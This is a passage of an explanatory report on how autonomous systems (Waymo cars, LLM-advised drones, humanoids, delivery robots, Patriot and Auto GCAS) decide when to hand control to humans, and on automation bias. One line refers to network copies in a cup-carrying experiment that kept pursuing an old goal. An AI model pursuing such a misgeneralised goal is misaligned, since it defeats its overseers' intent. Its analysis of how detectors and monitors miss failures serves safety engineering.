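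Engineers could calibrate separately on construction zones, but they would need enough labelled examples. The car would also have to detect the zone before it could apply the right threshold, which some of these cars failed to do.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

Another approach is to leave the label aside and measure whether the scene resembles the training data at all. The simplest detectors compute a distance. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the engineers record the usual value and spread of each one. For a new scene,

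distance² = the sum over all features of ((value − usual value) / usual spread)².

If one feature is 1 standard deviation from its usual value and another is 4, the squared distance is 1 + 16 = 17. When two independent features follow a bell curve, 99% of familiar scenes have a squared distance below 9.2, so a trigger set at 9.2 would fire for this scene. SPIRIT's Gaussian process used a related principle, judging each scan by its similarity to the training scans.

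The distance's reliability depends on which details the features capture. A network trained to find lanes may discard details that don't help with that task, so a coned-off lane may have almost the same features as an open one. Raindrops on the camera may also put an ordinary scene far from the training data even though the car could drive through it safely.

A second kind of detector compares several networks trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree on familiar scenes, where the data constrained their answers, and to disagree elsewhere. If five networks give "open" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.73 and the car should ask. Any of the first three alone might have let it continue. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computation of running one. The method also fails when all the networks have learned the same mistake, as when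 the copies in the cup-carrying experiment all kept agreeing on the old goal.

The third kind of check looks for conflicts between sources of information. A car may classify a lane as open from its camera images while its laser sensor detects a row of small objects across the entrance. A car could also estimate the depth of floodwater by comparing the height of the water's surface with the road height in its map. This check is the most promising for closed lanes because the sources can fail for different reasons. But a conflict doesn't show which source is right, and an outdated map will keep conflicting with the sensors.

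If two detectors each catch 70% of unfamiliar scenes and make independent mistakes, together they catch 91%. Combining them also raises more false alarms. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair has a rate of about 2%.

### The cost of false alarms

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The next table assumes that one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar and that each of 3,000 cars meets one new scene a minute. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented, but any detector has the same tradeoff, because making it more sensitive raises both.

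| Unfamiliar scenes caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Alarms per minute in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.9% | 153 |
| 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 32 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 33% | 4 |

If every alarm became a call, then even on an ordinary day the first setting would produce more than the 140 calls a minute that Waymo's agents could clear in the blackout example. The last setting is easy to staff but misses half the unfamiliar scenes.

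Published rates can also be too optimistic, because researchers have to choose the "unfamiliar" examples for their tests, and those that robots encounter in use may be harder. The failure monitor that Podolinsky and colleagues tested on simulated robot arms caught fewer failures and gave more false alarms on new tasks than on familiar ones. At its loosest setting, false alarms on new tasks exceeded the limit that the calibration was supposed to enforce. The same problem applies to a monitor on a car. In the June filing, Waymo gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for its new software.

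A car can tolerate more false alarms if its first response is mild. Slowing from 65 to 50 mph for a few seconds is far less disruptive than a call or a stop, so the car can slow on weak evidence and call only on stronger evidence. Waymo's June rule of slowing in a possible construction zone makes sense for this reason. The flood shows that the rule also needs a point at which the car must stop if the doubt remains. In fast traffic even slowing can be dangerous, because drivers behind may not expect it.

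### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

Waymo's interim remedy for flooding uses weather information and map changes to keep cars away from certain roads at certain times. This limits the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive. The limit applies even if a car is 99.9% sure the road is dry, so the remedy avoids the problem of overconfidence.

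These triggers suit hazards that somebody knows about in advance. The Phoenix construction zones were planned, so a current list of closures could have kept all six cars out if the road agency's records were correct and reached the cars in time. A list would not help with a burst water main or a traffic break that police started two minutes ago. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that California's updated rules let local officials restrict automated vehicles' access to an area during an emergency, which covers some of these cases if an official acts quickly and the message gets through.

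Restrictions reduce service, and how much they reduce it depends on how precisely the rule picks out the danger. Suppose driving into impassable water has a loss of 1,000, cancelling or diverting a trip has a loss of 5, and the car fails to stop for half of the floods it meets. If one trip in 1,000 during heavy rain meets such a flood, the expected loss from driving is 0.5 per trip, so banning all trips in heavy rain would lose ten times as much as it prevented. On a low-lying road where one trip in 50 meets a flood, the expected loss is 10, so closing that road is worthwhile. Waymo's choice to restrict particular places at particular times is therefore better than stopping the whole service whenever it rains, as long as Waymo knows which roads flood.

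The freeway restriction is much blunter. Waymo offered freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), and all five have lost it, even on nights and stretches with no construction. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer. A narrower rule, such as avoiding any freeway with a scheduled closure that night, would preserve most of the service. But Waymo had already tried in June to keep its cars out of planned closures, and more of them entered closed lanes in the autumn. The DMV therefore had good reason not to rely on another narrow rule until Waymo showed that it worked.

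### Waymo's safety record

Waymo replies that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Potter reports the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, over the miles its cars drove without a human driver. Waymo also stresses that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. If the record holds on freeways, the restriction could do harm by sending some riders back to human drivers.

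But an average this good can hide a serious weakness. Suppose Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on ordinary roads but ten times as many in construction zones, and that one mile in 1,000 is in a construction zone. If human drivers crash equally often in both places, Waymo's overall rate would still be 94% lower than theirs, so the record is compatible with the DMV's concern. Riders benefit from the low average, while road workers bear the risk from a car that enters a closed lane.

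A more useful comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter coned-off lanes per million freeway miles. People also drive into these lanes when they are drunk, distracted or confused by the cones. Waymo could calculate its own rate from its logs.

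## Drones and walking robots that cannot stop and wait

A car can usually wait for an answer by stopping, even if it stops in a bad place. A drone drains its battery even while it hovers, and a two-legged robot needs working motors to stay upright. Both need something safe to do while they wait for an answer from a person or a large AI model.

### Keeping a landing site within reach

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that lets a drone query a slow language model in flight. A fast detector flags unusual scenes, and the language model classifies them as dangerous or not. Meanwhile, a planner keeps the drone on paths from which it can still reach a safe place.

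Vision software first turns the camera image into a short list of objects and where they are, such as "drone on the red box". A small language model converts the list into an embedding, a row of numbers that comes out similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The detector compares it with the embeddings of scenes from earlier, uneventful flights. In the simplest version,

anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any earlier scene).

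In most of the tests, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores for ordinary scenes, so about one ordinary scene in 20 would also raise a flag. However, a flag only makes the drone cautious for a few seconds. The large language model then either has the drone carry on or picks one of several recovery regions, such as a field or a car park.

About ten times a second, the planner computes one path to the goal and one to each recovery region it is keeping available. It imposes two conditions on them:

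- All the paths begin with the same first movement, so the drone's next move never rules out every recovery.
- The recovery paths stay identical for the first *K* seconds, the longest time the language model should need, and only then branch off to their separate regions.

When the detector raises a flag, the drone sends its question while following the shared stretch. If the answer is "carry on", it returns to its path to the goal. If the answer is the field, the drone takes the branch to it, which is still open.

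Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region within a fixed time of the flag. The proof assumes that a recovery path exists at the start, that the answer arrives within *K* seconds and that the drone moves as the planner's model predicts. The drone must also be able to stay safely in the region, for example by landing. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model chose the right region.

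### Waiting three seconds or ten

A drone flying at 5 m/s covers 15 metres during a three-second wait, so it may only commit to a path that keeps a landing site reachable throughout that distance.

Suppose a drone's battery requires it to be over a landing site within 20 seconds, and the only site is a field 40 metres behind it. If the drone flies on for three seconds while it waits for an answer, the field will be 55 metres away, and flying back at full speed will take 11 seconds. The drone would reach the field after 14 seconds in total, so it can safely keep going for those three seconds.

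If the answer takes ten seconds, the drone will have flown 50 metres and the field will be 90 metres away. Getting back would take 18 seconds, and it has ten left. To keep the field within reach, its forward speed during a wait of *K* seconds can be at most

60/*K* − 5 metres per second,

or its top speed of 5 m/s if that is lower.

| Longest wait for an answer | What the drone may do meanwhile | Flight back to the field afterwards |
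|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Fly on at 5 m/s | 11 s |
| 6 s | Fly on at 5 m/s | 14 s |
| 10 s | Fly on at 1 m/s | 10 s |
| 12 s | Hover | 8 s |
| 15 s | Fly back towards the field at 1 m/s | 5 s |

The planner needs the longest possible wait in advance. If it allows for three seconds and the answer takes ten, the drone will be 15 metres further on when the three seconds are up. It can then hover for six more seconds, but it must leave for the field at the nine-second mark, one second before the answer arrives. The drone therefore needs a default choice for late answers, which Sinha and colleagues leave to future work.

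This calculation requires a good model of how the drone moves. Engineers who lack one can measure the deadline by experiment, as *PREFAIL* did for a robot arm.

### What happened in the drone tests

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. In every flight, AESOP reached the region that the language model chose. An earlier planner, which kept recovery paths open but ignored the delay, succeeded in 23% of flights. It kept flying towards the goal while it waited for the language model, so the chosen region was often out of reach by the time the answer came. A planner that looked for a recovery path only after getting the answer succeeded in 15%, so keeping paths open helped little unless the planner also allowed for the delay.

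In the simulation, the team assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. For the real drone, they sent 500 test questions to GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds to answer on average. They set the deadline, *K*, at 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of the answers. The drone flew at no more than 1 m/s and tried to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, it pulled back and landed on a blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. When there was an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down until the model classified the keyboard as harmless. No answer came late, but the team describes only four situations, and one answer in 20 would be expected to miss this deadline.

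A more accurate model would have been too slow for the drone. In a text-only test with an air taxi, GPT-4 reasoning step by step recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and raised a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and raised a false alarm on 28%. But GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average to answer queries from the real drone, which planned only ten seconds ahead. Newer models will have different delays and error rates, but designers will still have to trade speed against accuracy.

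AESOP also depends on its vision software. In simulated driving scenes, the best text-based detector was right 94% of the time with a correct list of objects, but only about 70% of the time with the list the vision software produced. Sinha and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the simulated images, which differed from the photographs the software was trained on. An object missing from the list is still a problem for both the detector and the large model, because they use the same kind of list.

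### A person as the slow adviser

The planner needs only a maximum waiting time, so a person could in principle replace the language model. Sinha and colleagues didn't test this, and people's answers are slower and more variable. Participants in Lu and colleagues' experiment needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the cars around them were, not counting any delay from a network or a queue. The deadline might have to be 20 or 30 seconds for most operators to meet it.

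Such a long deadline would affect every flight, because the planner must keep suitable recovery paths available even when nothing is wrong. In the example above, a drone that allows 15 seconds for an answer would have to turn back as soon as it raised a flag, and it could never fly far from a landing site.

A more practical arrangement is to let software choose the recovery region within a few seconds and ask a person once the drone has landed, which is its nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition. The person could then decide without a deadline whether to resume the flight. No person would make the first and most urgent choice, but asking one would not help if the answer came after the landing sites were out of reach.

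### When robots must build the link to the operator

In a cave or a collapsed building, a robot may have no connection to a person. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a fleet of robots that explores such places and forms a chain to relay video and commands whenever one of them needs help.

While exploring, the robots meet in pairs at agreed times and places to exchange maps and requests. One of them regularly returns to the operator as a messenger. When it delivers a request, software finds the shortest route from the operator to the robot that needs help. The software places relay points along the route, each as far from the previous point as the signal allows, and assigns robots to them so that the last robot arrives as early as possible. The operator can also walk along the route to shorten the chain of relay robots.

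The main simulation had eight robots in a 65 by 57 metre cave. They could communicate only within 5 metres and in direct line of sight. With one robot asking and seven relaying, the chain could reach at most 40 metres, so an operator who stayed at the entrance could not help robots in every part of the cave.

| How the operator helped | Requests completed | Average time from finding a problem to solving it | Time until the map and all requests were finished |
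|---|---|---|---|
| FlyKites | 100% | 304 s | 1,571 s |
| Only after the exploration | 100% | 894 s | 1,647 s |
| By walking to each robot | 100% | 424 s | 3,105 s |
| From a fixed position | 60% | Not all solved | Never |
| Through a chain that could not move directly to the next request | 100% | 426 s | 2,792 s |

In a real office, three ground robots formed a chain that let the operator inspect one room and push open the door of another. The robots had explored the main office by 107 seconds and completed both requests at 523 seconds.

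An average of five minutes per request is acceptable for a wheeled robot that can stand still. For a drone with 20 minutes of battery, it would use a quarter of the flight, and the relay drones would have to hover too. Each request also keeps as many as seven other robots from exploring, so the cost of asking, *A*, is far higher than the operator's time alone. A robot in such a fleet should try more solutions on its own before asking.

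### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

An industrial robot arm is bolted to the floor. If someone presses its emergency stop, the motors lose power, the brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot, however, balances by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet. It may topple even with every joint locked, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE.

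The average humanoid in the study group's data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height is leaning by 5 degrees when its joints lock, it will hit the floor about 1.2 seconds later with its head moving at roughly 7 m/s, assuming it falls as a rigid body with its weight spread evenly. No remote operator could understand the scene and respond in that time, so the robot needs to be able to catch itself or fall safely without help.

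One measure of balance that the study group lists is the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model,

distance to the capture point = speed × √(height of the centre of mass / *g*),

measured forward from the centre of mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s has its capture point 9 centimetres ahead, which may still be under its foot. At 1 m/s the point is 30 centimetres ahead, so the robot has to take another step before it can stand still. Cutting the power in mid-stride prevents that step.

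A humanoid robot has to keep balancing even while paused. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* recommends that humanoids slow down, change route or pause instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. This is sensible while the balance system works, but a robot with an empty battery or a failed leg motor can't stand still and wait.

### What the new standards would require

Most robot safety standards assume a machine that stays upright without having to balance. Prather and Keller propose repeatable tests of standing, walking, carrying loads and handling objects, with pass marks that depend on where the robot will work. One test would deliberately make the robot fall and measure the force of the impact, its final position and how often it recovers. The robot could also monitor its own balance during normal work and switch to a more cautious mode when its stability margin gets too small.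 That switch would be an escalation trigger based on physical stability instead of perception confidence.

They also sketch a rule for people nearby. When someone comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot would keep both feet on the ground and adopt a pose that would make it fall away from the person if it lost power. They offer this as an illustration, but the distance looks too short. For a robot 1.63 metres tall, someone walking at 1.5 m/s would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. If the robot needs a second to finish its step and another to settle, it has to react when the person is at least 3 metres away. It must also recognise the person, though mistaking a coat rack for someone and standing still would do little harm.

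Falls will still happen, so the study group suggests soft contact surfaces, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead frames to catch robots in hazardous areas. It acknowledges that good test results may not carry over to real work, because nobody can test every combination of task, floor and disturbance.

ISO 25785-1 will be the first international standard dedicated to machines that balance themselves. BSI explains that the standards for industrial arms and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of these machines. Work on the new standard began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of the European version to January 2026.

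ISO, the international standards body, lists the text as a committee draft. It would cover self-balancing industrial robots on legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO's public summary describes the machines and hazards covered, but not what a robot must do when someone presses the stop button. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

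Home humanoids therefore fall outside it. ISO points to an existing standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, but Prather and Keller note that it requires only designs that minimise instability and doesn't address robots that balance actively. The gap is serious because a home may contain small children and frail people, whom a falling robot could trap.

### Remote operators in the home

1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for about $20,000. When it opened orders in October 2025, every chore required a remote operator (DroneXL, 2025). The robot still needed human help in February 2026, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). In July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cited a Wired interview that revealed engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a new demonstration. 1X planned to deliver the robot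 by December 2026 but had not said, according to OODA Loop, which tasks would still need a person.

Owners of 1X's home humanoid robot, NEO, can schedule an expert to help with any chore it hasn't learned, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the expert controls the robot through a virtual reality headset during the session. The owner must approve before an operator takes over, and can set areas that the robot may not enter, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO, a $20,000 Home Humanoid*.

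NEO gets human help when its owner has scheduled a session, regardless of how confident the robot is. Scheduling suits chores known to be too hard for the robot, and it lets 1X plan its staffing, which makes a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout less likely. But a booked session doesn't help when NEO misreads something during a chore it can supposedly do.

The operator can't take over balance either. In the falling-body model above, a growing lean more than doubles in 300 milliseconds, which is about the delay on some robotaxi links. The robot has to keep itself upright while the operator guides its hands. If it starts to fall, it must act without waiting for the operator, just as some fighter jets take control from the pilot when they are about to hit the ground.

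### Delivery robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots have an easier problem because they are stable on their wheels and can usually stop and wait for a remote operator. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports figures from Woowa Brothers, whose robots have made commercial deliveries in Seoul for two years. The robots now cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of what they were, and one operator supervises more than 20 robots instead of two or three. The last two figures are consistent, since an operator who gets an eighth as many calls per robot can serve about eight times as many robots.

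The share of distance understates how much a robot depends on people, though. On a delivery of 1.5 kilometres, the remaining 0.8% is 12 metres, about the width of a road. A robot that needed a person to steer it across one road on every trip could still score 99.2%. Time spent waiting for an operator doesn't count, because a stationary robot covers no distance. Interventions per delivery and minutes spent waiting would be more informative.

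Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 robots in the United States, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut interventions by a third. Rojas doesn't give the number of interventions before or after, so the remaining workload is unclear.

Waiting can also burden other people. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a delivery robot that had got stuck, and other studies in which stuck robots blocked part of a path. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that no remote operator was controlling the robot, and that its system for predicting pedestrians' movements and giving way to them had instead made it get in the man's way.

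A walking robot that is unsure about crossing a road should ask a human while it is still at the kerb, and set off only if it can finish crossing or turn back without more help. At 1.2 m/s, it takes ten seconds to cross a 12-metre road. If it stops halfway and waits ten seconds for an answer, it doubles its time among the traffic, and the lights may change before it moves again.

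## Patriot missiles and automatic jet recovery

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets both rely on a person and a computer to share decisions that must be made in seconds. Patriot's computer identifies the target, and its operators are supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. They failed to do so twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and three allied aircrew died. With Auto GCAS, the pilot flies and the computer takes over only when the jet is about to hit the ground.

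### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Patriot's computer classified targets by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, had to cover the many types available worldwide, they were so broad that a descending Tornado that didn't answer the IFF signal met them.

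The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its criteria, so the reply's absence only appeared to confirm the computer's classification. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, and this fault misled both the computer and the Patriot crew.

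The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry thought better information about the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

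If the crew had waited, the aircraft would probably have been saved, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms.

### The F-18

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, while Patriot works in crowded airspace where targets are easier to misidentify.

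After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks", according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed target, its seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, and the strike killed the pilot.

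The standby rule gave a person control over the shot, but the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot that readying a launcher would fire it. A separate command to fire would have made the decision explicit.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits this officer better than it fits Uber's test operator, who had broken a rule she knew about.

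### A rare error among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles and took two mistaken shots, so 18% of its 11 engagements were mistakes. Measured against the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, that is only one mistake for every 20,500. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, they would have been 0.2% of engagements. Patriot can therefore look reliable in the heavy missile attacks it was designed for but dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

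*Machine Failing* gives a higher figure, three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third, a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The battery did not fire, so two in 11 is the better measure of Patriot's mistaken shots.

The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements against real missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. However, it found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly. The system had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

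*Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF faults left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more blame on Patriot's development, in which users could give feedback only when it was too late to change the design. Testers had found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the fault remained and operators' training did not cover it.

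The Tornado case partly supports both views. The crew had the authority to hold fire but no good reason to use it. A link to headquarters or permission to wait might have helped them, but more authority would not have.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads people to miss problems the machine does not report and to follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

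Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report events, the students using it noticed 59% of them, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and were always correct.

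If Patriot crews behaved like these students, human approval would stop only about a third of mistaken shots. Professional crews might do better, but the students had reliable gauges to check, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing comparable. The effect can also be much smaller. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

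The human error rate *h* in the cost rule therefore depends on what the person sees first. A company will underestimate *h* if it measures it by showing people scenes without the machine's label, but people see the label in real use.

Training and better displays can reduce the bias. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience the aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate the risk.

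In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled significantly less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This is good evidence for showing operators the machine's confidence if it is well calibrated. Patriot's criteria were so broad that such a display might have shown high confidence in the wrong label for the Tornado.

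The Army made similar changes after 2003. Hawley reports that it added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes. Hawley doubts that any training can make people reliable supervisors of a system that is nearly always right.

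After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction did the coalition no harm.

### How a jet decides to pull up

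Auto GCAS deals with a single hazard, a pilot flying a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain, and the aircraft tracks its position with GPS and motion sensors. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA presentation, sets out the calculation that the system repeats throughout the flight:

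1. It scans the map ahead and takes the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a simple profile of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, with a short delay, a roll to level wings, a pull of 5 g and a climb.
3. It compares the two. At the moment the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot starts the recovery.

This trigger depends on how much longer anyone could wait before a recovery would come too late. Skoog calls this "available reaction time" and considers it a better measure than distance.

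A simple model shows why. In a 5 g pull, about 4 g is left to bend the flight path upwards once gravity is accounted for. The height lost while pulling out of a dive is then roughly

height lost = speed² / (4*g*) × (1 − cos *θ*),

where *θ* is the dive angle and *g* is 9.8 m/s². The table applies this to a jet flying at 250 m/s, or about 490 knots, with its wings already level.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Time left at 500 m above the ground | Height at which half a second is left |
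|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 96 m | 4.7 s | 139 m |
| 40° | 373 m | 0.8 s | 453 m |
| 60° | 797 m | Too late by 1.4 s | 905 m |

A trigger fixed at 500 metres would interrupt the shallow dive more than four seconds early and fail to save the aircraft in the steep one. A trigger set at half a second works for all three dives. The F-22's version uses a preset altitude, which made it simpler to install but loses this advantage.

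### Why it waits

Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16. Air Force Magazine quotes Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's programme, as saying these had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and the systems often warned conscious pilots so early that they ignored them or switched them off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, also identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation.

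Fighter pilots often fly low or dive at the ground on purpose. The team had pilots fly towards the ground at many angles and found that they didn't want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Auto GCAS therefore acts when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain. A pilot who was in control would almost certainly have pulled up by then, so a continuing dive is evidence that something is wrong.

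The remaining time is also too short for a takeover request, since even alert drivers usually need longer to respond. The system sounds a warning and shows converging arrows on the pilot's display, but does not wait for a reply. A pilot can override it or pull harder than it does, and the first pilot it saved pulled 7 g.

The designers ranked their aims in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last, even though it was the system's purpose, because the earlier warnings had shown that a system that interferes too often gets switched off.

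### Test results and aircraft saved

The main test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 141 flight hours, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). On the last flight, the pilot flew so low that an engineer on board saw dirt rising from the desert floor, and the system did not activate needlessly. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail.

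Auto GCAS has since been tested in real emergencies. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor kept calling "recover" over the radio. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system had already begun to roll the aircraft upright when the student woke and pulled up as well.

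Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014, according to the latest count. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes the count to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced in December 2026 that Israel would install the system. Lockheed Martin's older page, *Auto GCAS*, gives the same totals, so the company may not have updated them recently.

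Counting saves also requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered anyway. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three F-22 incidents, which are not part of the F-16 count. The Air Force Safety Center credits the software with saves in all three, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts only one as definite.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. This figure is a projection, but the system's saves so far make a strong case for using it. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will fit it to two more types of aircraft.

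### Why a missile battery cannot copy the jet

Patriot in automatic mode and Auto GCAS both put the human "on the loop", which means the human can veto an action but the system doesn't need approval to act. This is acceptable in the jet because of the nature of the task.

The ground doesn't move, nobody disguises it, and a map shows where it is. A mistaken recovery normally takes a few seconds of the pilot's time and spoils a manoeuvre, while a missed one can be fatal. Waiting also has almost no downside, because the recovery still works at the last moment and the evidence of danger keeps getting stronger.

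Even this recovery can be dangerous, because a jet that suddenly pulls up could hit another aircraft. Engineers have therefore developed a companion system in which aircraft exchange data and choose among nine escape manoeuvres. A heavily loaded transport plane might be unable to climb over a mountain and have to turn aside instead. A single safe response becomes harder to find as the task departs from one fighter flying over fixed terrain.

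A Patriot crew has no such response. Firing at a friendly aircraft kills the people aboard, and holding fire against a real missile may kill the soldiers below. If the two losses are equal, the crew should fire only when the target is more likely hostile than friendly. In Iraq there were about 4,500 friendly sorties for each enemy ballistic missile. At that ratio, even if every enemy missile and only one in 4,500 friendly sorties met the criteria for firing, a target that met them would be hostile only half the time.

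Patriot crews could still use one part of the jet's design by holding fire until the last moment at which an interceptor would protect them. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado. But a late shot leaves no time for a second one and brings the interception closer to the ground, and the coalition wanted to destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads. Waiting is therefore better suited to an uncertain target in a quiet sky than to a large missile attack.

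### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but exempts systems that are not weapons, so it should not apply to Auto GCAS.

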